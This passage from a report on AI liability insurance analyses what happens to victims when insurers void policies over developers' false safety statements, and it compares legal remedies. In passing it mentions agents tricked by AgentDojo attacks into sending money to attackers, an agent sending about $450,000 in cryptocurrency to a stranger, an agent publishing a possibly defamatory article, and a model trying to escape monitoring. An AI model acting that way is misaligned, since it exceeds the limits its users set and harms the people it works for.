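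The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA issued it as a "class deviation", a departure from its usual regulations that lets it use the clause before completing a formal rulemaking. Will describes it as policy that lasts until GSA withdraws it or, after another round of public comment, makes it a regulation. GSA also planned to add it on 6 November to its Multiple Award Schedule, standing contracts that many agencies buy from. Contracting officers may add it to existing contracts but don't have to, so two agencies using the same model may have different rights.

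### Promises to attorneys general

A public official can sometimes negotiate safety promises without buying anything. State attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI began as a non-profit. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its business arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. To do so, it needed to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters.

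On 28 October 2025, Delaware's Kathy Jennings said in a statement that she did not object, and California's Rob Bonta announced a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. OpenAI had agreed that its directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. The non-profit's Safety and Security Committee would keep the power to require safeguards and could stop the release of a model. OpenAI also agreed to give notice of significant changes to its governance.

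These commitments concern who makes decisions, not which safety controls exist. An attorney general could use company documents to check whether the committee still has its powers, but could hardly prove that a director who voted to release a model was thinking about profit. The committee could also keep its powers and never use them. A promise to the attorneys general that particular controls were in place would have been easier to test.

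The attorneys general have advantages over a customer. They don't need to show a financial loss of their own, OpenAI's terms of service don't limit what they can seek, and they can demand documents. Crowell & Moring reports that New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, created a unit on 17 November 2026 to enforce the RAISE Act and provide technical expertise for investigations. That expertise would help officials judge whether a developer's account of its controls was plausible.

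But Jennings and Bonta had the most bargaining power while OpenAI still needed them not to object to its restructuring. Now that the restructuring is complete, an attorney general who thinks OpenAI has broken a commitment would have to investigate and, if the company disagreed, persuade a court to enforce the commitment.

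## Who loses when cover is voided, and which remedies avoid that?

When an insurer voids a developer's liability policy, the people the developer harmed can lose far more than the developer does. A company can only pay what it owns, so if its assets don't cover the damage, its victims bear the rest. Motor-insurance law often avoids this by making the insurer pay the victim even if the policyholder lied. A contract can also penalise a false statement without reducing victims' compensation, for example through a larger deductible or a deposit the developer makes in advance.

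### What voiding does to victims

Suppose a developer has $300 million of assets and $500 million of liability cover. Its model causes $700 million of harm to strangers, and a court holds the developer liable for all of it. The insurer then finds that the insurance application contained a material falsehood about a safety control, and voids the policy. The table shows who pays, and repeats the comparison for a developer with $10 billion of assets. It ignores legal costs and the returned premium.

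| Developer's assets | What the insurer does | Insurer pays | Developer pays | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | Honours the policy | $500 million | $200 million | $700 million |
| $300 million | Voids the policy | Nothing | $300 million | $300 million |
| $10 billion | Honours the policy | $500 million | $200 million | $700 million |
| $10 billion | Voids the policy | Nothing | $700 million | $700 million |

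Voiding the smaller developer's policy costs its victims $400 million, more than half of what they are owed. It costs the developer's owners only $100 million, on top of the $200 million they would have lost anyway. If the richer developer's policy is voided, the developer bears the whole $500 million and its victims lose nothing.

Trout calls a firm judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay what it might owe. Such a firm has less reason to tell an insurer the truth. In the earlier formula for when a false answer is profitable, the lost cover (*L*) is worth only $100 million to the smaller developer, although the policy limit is $500 million. The rest of the penalty falls on people who did not lie.

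The victims might not even get $300 million. If the developer had borrowed money against its computer chips, the lender would normally take the chips first, and the victims would share what was left with other creditors.

Much the same happened to Scotbeef, which had misled nobody but lost the insurance money because the insolvent warehouse company had broken a warranty.

### How motor insurance protects victims

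Under European Union law, car owners must have liability insurance, and an insurer can't refuse to compensate an injured third party because the policyholder made a false statement. A recent case on this rule is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Mutuelle assurance des travailleurs mutualistes (Matmut) contre TN* (2024). In October 2012, a man identified as PQ insured a car in France with Matmut, stating that he was its only driver. In fact, the car belonged to another man, TN, who usually drove it and had a conviction for drink-driving. In September 2013, TN crashed the car while drunk and injured PQ, his passenger.

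The French courts declared the policy void because PQ had lied deliberately. The Court of Justice accepted that national law decides whether an insurance contract is valid, but held that Matmut could not rely on the invalidity to avoid paying a victim. Belanić (2026) sums up the court's attitude as "We have no jurisdiction but you have to pay!" in the title of *How Does the Court of the EU Understand the Nullity*.

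The rule protected PQ even though he had lied himself. The court allowed one exception, for an abuse of rights, but doubted that it applied, because PQ seemed to have lied to insure the car at a lower premium, not to exploit the EU's protection for victims. Marson and Ferris (2024), in *The Motor Vehicles Insurance Directive and the Nullifying of an Insurance Policy*, fear that insurers will use the exception to avoid paying other victims. That danger seems small for a stranger who knew nothing of the lie.

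Many American states also restrict rescission against injured third parties. In New York, section 313 of the Vehicle and Traffic Law governs how insurers cancel car policies. A state appeals court held in *Liberty Mutual v. McClellan* (1987) that the section replaces insurers' ordinary right to void a policy retroactively for fraud, so they can cancel only for the future. The court reasoned that this makes insurers responsible for discovering fraud before they issue a policy, or as soon as possible afterwards. The rule is less strict in Michigan, where the Supreme Court decided in *Bazzi v. Sentinel* (2018) that judges must weigh whether rescission is fair as between the insurer and an innocent third party.

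Another approach is to let the insurer void the policy and have a guarantee fund pay the victim. In the British case *Colley v Motor Insurers' Bureau* (2022), a father had insured a car and wrongly stated that only he and his partner would drive it. According to the law publisher ICLR, the insurer obtained a court declaration that it could void the policy, so an injured passenger turned to the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which motor insurers fund. The Court of Appeal upheld a ruling that the bureau had to compensate the passenger. The UK and France changed their laws in 2019 to stop motor insurers from avoiding victims' claims in this way, according to Marson and Ferris.

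A guarantee fund works well when thousands of drivers share the cost of each uninsured accident. A fund for frontier AI would be harder to arrange because there are few developers. If four rivals had to make up the $400 million shortfall in the example, each would pay $100 million for a lie it had no part in.

### What nuclear law does and doesn't waive

American reactor operators must also have liability cover. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission require operators' insurance policies to include waivers of certain legal defences. The waivers apply after a release of radiation so serious that the commission declares it an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The operator then can't argue that it was not at fault, that the victim was careless or that the law gives it immunity as a charity or public body. Nor can it object that a claim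 is too late if the victim sued within three years of discovering the injury and its cause. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes this as a duty to waive most legal defences.

The statute's list does not mention false statements to the insurer. The waivers make it easier for a victim to show that the operator owes compensation, but they don't clearly stop an insurer from arguing that it owes the operator nothing. The model policy in the online US federal regulations (eCFR) still says that the insurers issued it "in reliance upon the truth" of the operator's representations.

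Other terms of that policy reduce the chance that an insurer will discover a problem only after an accident. The insurers may inspect the plant and its records at any time. If an inspector finds a condition that seems unduly dangerous and the operator won't correct it, the insurers can suspend the operator's cover by the end of the commission's next business day. To cancel the policy, they normally have to give the operator and the commission 90 days' notice, which gives the commission time to act before a reactor loses its cover.

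Victims of a nuclear accident also don't depend on one insurer. If the damage exceeds the first layer of cover, the operators of all large reactors contribute. The U.S. Code sets each reactor's maximum contribution at $95.8 million per accident, before adjustment for inflation.

An AI law that copied only the nuclear waivers would help victims prove their claims against a developer, but might leave the developer's insurer free to void the policy. To prevent that, the law would also need a rule like the one for car insurance. Without such a law, a developer and its insurer could write the same rule into their policy, and a large customer could insist on it before buying.

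### When the insurer pays first and recovers later

An insurer that has to pay the victim can still pursue the person who misled it. Under the French rule, given in English in French Business Law's *Article L211-7-1 of the French Insurance Code*, the insurer compensates the victims, then takes over their rights against whoever was responsible for the accident, up to the amount it has paid. French courts also make a policyholder who deliberately lied repay the insurer. However, the Court of Justice of the EU would not let Matmut recover everything from PQ, because he was also a victim and full repayment would have taken away his compensation.

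American trucking insurance works similarly. Federal rules require many trucking companies' policies to include an endorsement called MCS-90. Under it, the insurer pays members of the public injured by the company's trucks, even if the company broke the policy's terms, and the company promises to reimburse the insurer. The endorsement exists for the public's benefit, and in *Clarendon National Insurance v. Insurance Co. of the West*, a federal judge held that it provided no cover in a dispute between two insurers over which should ultimately pay.

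Under this arrangement, the smaller developer's insurer would pay the victims $500 million. The developer would pay them the remaining $200 million and have $100 million left. The insurer could recover that $100 million but would lose the other $400 million. If the developer had $10 billion, the insurer could recover all $500 million. The right to recover is therefore worth most against companies that could have paid the victims without insurance, and nothing against a company that has spent all its money on them.

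How much the victims recover also depends on who is paid first. If the insurer and the victims had equal claims to the developer's $300 million, they would share it in proportion to what each was owed. The insurer would get about $214 million and the victims about $86 million, so the victims would receive only $586 million in total. A law or policy that adopts this arrangement should therefore bar the insurer from recovering anything until the developer has paid its victims in full.

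An insurer would have to charge honest developers for the money it couldn't recover from dishonest ones, but the amount may be modest. Suppose one developer in ten hides that it lacks a control, and that such a developer has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of causing the $700 million accident. The average cost per policy would be 10 per cent × 0.5 per cent × $400 million, or $200,000 a year. An insurer could probably include that in the price of a $500 million policy.

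The smaller developer would have as much reason to tell the truth as under rescission, because its owners would lose the full $300 million either way. The insurer would have more reason to check the application, because it could no longer avoid the loss by finding a falsehood afterwards.

### Penalties that leave most of the policy alone

An exclusion tied to the cause of the loss, like Hamilton's, is narrower than rescission because it preserves cover for unrelated accidents. If the smaller developer lacked misuse monitoring and its model gave dangerous medical advice for an unrelated reason, the victims would still receive the full amount. But if the lack of monitoring caused the accident, the exclusion would leave them $400 million short, just as rescission would.

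A larger deductible can protect all of them. The policy could raise the developer's share of any loss to $100 million if it misdescribed a listed control. The insurer would pay the victims the full $500 million and then bill the developer for its share. In the example, the developer would use up all its assets paying $200 million to the victims and $100 million to the insurer. Its owners would lose as much as they would under rescission, but the victims would lose nothing. The developer with $10 billion would face a weaker penalty than under rescission, losing $100 million instead of $500 million.

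The policy has to be clear about who pays first. Under some policies, the insurer owes nothing until the insured has paid its own share, so if the developer is bankrupt, the insurer might never have to pay. In New York, the insurer might also have to prove that the false answer was material, because raising the deductible partly defeats the developer's claim.

The mildest penalty is to make the developer repay its premium discount, so if it saved $1 million by claiming to have a control, it repays $1 million. This hardly affects the victims, but, as Lando's example showed, it doesn't deter lying. The UK's proportionate remedy for careless mistakes is stricter but can hurt victims. If the insurer reduced its payment by a third, the smaller developer's victims would be about $67 million short.

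Agreed damages are a sum the parties fix in advance for breaking a promise, so an insurer can claim them even without an accident. New York's highest court held in *Truck Rent-A-Center v. Puritan Farms 2nd* (1977) that such a sum is enforceable if it is reasonably proportionate to the probable loss and the actual loss would be difficult to estimate. If the sum is plainly disproportionate, it is a penalty and the court will not enforce it.

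Suppose a false answer costs an insurer $1 million in lost premium and $2 million for an audit of the developer's other answers. The insurer would have a good case for agreed damages of $3 million, but would struggle to justify $50 million. It should record its calculation when it writes the contract, and set a lower figure for a late report than for falsely claiming to have a safety control that never existed.

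The UK Supreme Court is more permissive. In *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), it asked whether the sum was out of all proportion to a legitimate interest in having the promise kept. In a case decided at the same time, it upheld an £85 charge against a driver who had overstayed by 56 minutes in a free car park, although the overstay had cost the operator nothing. An insurer has a similar interest in truthful answers because its prices depend on them, so it could probably justify a sum somewhat above its expected loss.

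Termination leaves the insurer liable for accidents that have already happened, so the victims in the example would receive their $700 million. It mainly affects people harmed later, because a developer known for lying might find no other insurer and might keep operating uninsured. A notice period like the 90 days in nuclear policies would give customers and regulators time to respond. For a developer that can easily replace its cover, termination may cost little more than a higher premium.

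### Money set aside in advance

A penalty is useful only if the developer can pay it. Collateral addresses this by having a third party hold the money before anything goes wrong. If a developer deposits $100 million with a bank to guarantee its promises, the bank can pay victims even if the developer later goes bankrupt. But the developer can't use the money in the meantime. If it could have earned 8 per cent a year elsewhere, the deposit costs it up to $8 million a year, even if it keeps every promise.

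AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests using investors' money instead, raised through catastrophe bonds. A separate legal entity would hold the money, and the developer would pay the investors a yearly return. If a disaster met the bond's definition, the entity would release the money for compensation and the investors would lose it. The trigger could be a court's award of damages, which is accurate but slow, or a measurable event, which is faster but harder to define well.

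The article estimates that if five leading developers each paid about $10 million a year, they could support a fund of $350 million to $500 million. This protection is expensive, because the developers would pay 10 to 14 per cent of the fund each year against an expected loss of 2 per cent. Each developer's payment would also depend on an independent rating of its safety practices, so a developer that misled the raters could owe more while the compensation fund stayed intact. To keep it intact, the bond's terms would have to stop investors from reclaiming their money because of the lie.

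Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, apply collateral to much smaller promises. Their system is for companies that provide AI agents. It uses a blockchain, a shared digital ledger that is very hard to alter, and a program on the blockchain that holds the company's deposit. A claim works as follows:

1. The company registers a precise promise, such as "the email assistant will write only to addresses on this list", and deposits money to back it. It also sets the payout for a breach. It can't change the promise afterwards without registering a new one.
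2. While the agent works, software records each action it takes through its tools, such as sending an email. After each action, the software sends the user a signed digital fingerprint of the record so far. If the company later alters the record, it will no longer match.
3. A user who thinks the agent has broken the promise files a claim and puts down a small bond.
4. The company has three days to send the record to an independent verifier. The verifier's software compares the record with the fingerprints and then checks whether the agent kept the promise.
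5. If the agent broke the promise, the user receives the payout and gets the bond back. If it didn't, the company receives the bond. The user also wins if the company sends no record or one that doesn't match.

Under the last rule, a company that withholds or alters the record loses automatically. This is a considerable advantage over ordinary insurance disputes, where Integris and Travelers had to gather evidence from firms that had strong reasons not to provide it.

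Hua and colleagues tested the system on recorded runs from three benchmarks for AI agents. It detected a violation in 451 of the 709 runs that contained one, or 63.6 per cent. They then changed two of the benchmarks to record more information, such as the user's approval of each exact action, and the rate rose to 79.8 per cent. The system also reported violations in about 7 per cent of runs that contained none. In one false alarm, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to their wife and typed her address in the request. The address was not on the approved list, so the system counted the email as a violation.

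The overall detection rate is raised considerably by AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers try to trick agents into actions such as sending money to the attackers. The system caught 93 per cent of the successful attacks there, because a list of permitted recipients exposes most of them. On the other two benchmarks combined, it caught only 18 per cent of violations, or 59 per cent with the fuller records. The labels for those two came mainly from a vote among three AI models. Human reviewers agreed with the result in 51 of the 60 runs they checked.

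The researchers also filed 16 test claims on a live blockchain. In two, the company had deleted a forbidden action from the record before committing it to the blockchain. The system caught the deletion only when the user had a signed fingerprint. Recording a session cost less than one cent in blockchain fees.

These results support using the system for narrow promises about recorded actions. For example, an agent called Lobstar Wilde sent cryptocurrency worth about $450,000 to a stranger who had asked for about $320. Software could easily have checked that payment against a cap. But it could not have judged whether an article another agent published about a programmer was defamatory. It can check whether the user approved a general-purpose computer command, but not what the command did.

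A developer could use the same method to promise that two people will approve every export of model weights, if its export tool records both approvals, but not to promise that its monitoring will catch a model trying to escape. The method also relies on the company installing the recording software correctly, so it would not reveal an export that bypassed the software. A dishonest company could trigger violations in its own sessions and reclaim its deposit before its customers could claim it.

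The company fixes the amount of the payout in advance. The payout goes to the agent's user, so the strangers in the $700 million example would receive nothing from such a system. To help them, a developer would have to reserve its deposit for injured third parties and make it much larger.

The table compares the remedies for the developer with $300 million of assets. The costs exclude the $200 million it would have to pay its victims anyway.

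| Remedy | Cost to the developer | Effect on victims | What the other side must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescission | $100 million, all it has left | They lose $400 million | A material falsehood in the application |
| Insurer pays, then recovers | $100 million | None, if the developer must pay them before the insurer | A falsehood that gives the insurer a right to repayment |
| Exclusion tied to the cause | $100 million if the missing control caused the accident, otherwise nothing | They lose $400 million or nothing | That the control was missing and its absence caused the harm |
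| Deductible that rises to $100 million | $100 million | None, if the insurer pays them first | The falsehood, and possibly its materiality |
| Repayment of the discount | $1 million | None | The falsehood and the difference in price |
| Agreed damages | About $3 million | None | The broken promise, and a reasonable basis for the sum if the developer challenges it |
| Termination | The cost of finding new cover | None now, but people harmed later may have no insurer to pay them | A breach that the contract lists as grounds for termination |
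| Collateral | The lost deposit, and the cost of tying up the money | They gain if the deposit is reserved for them | A breach that shows up in a record or an audit |
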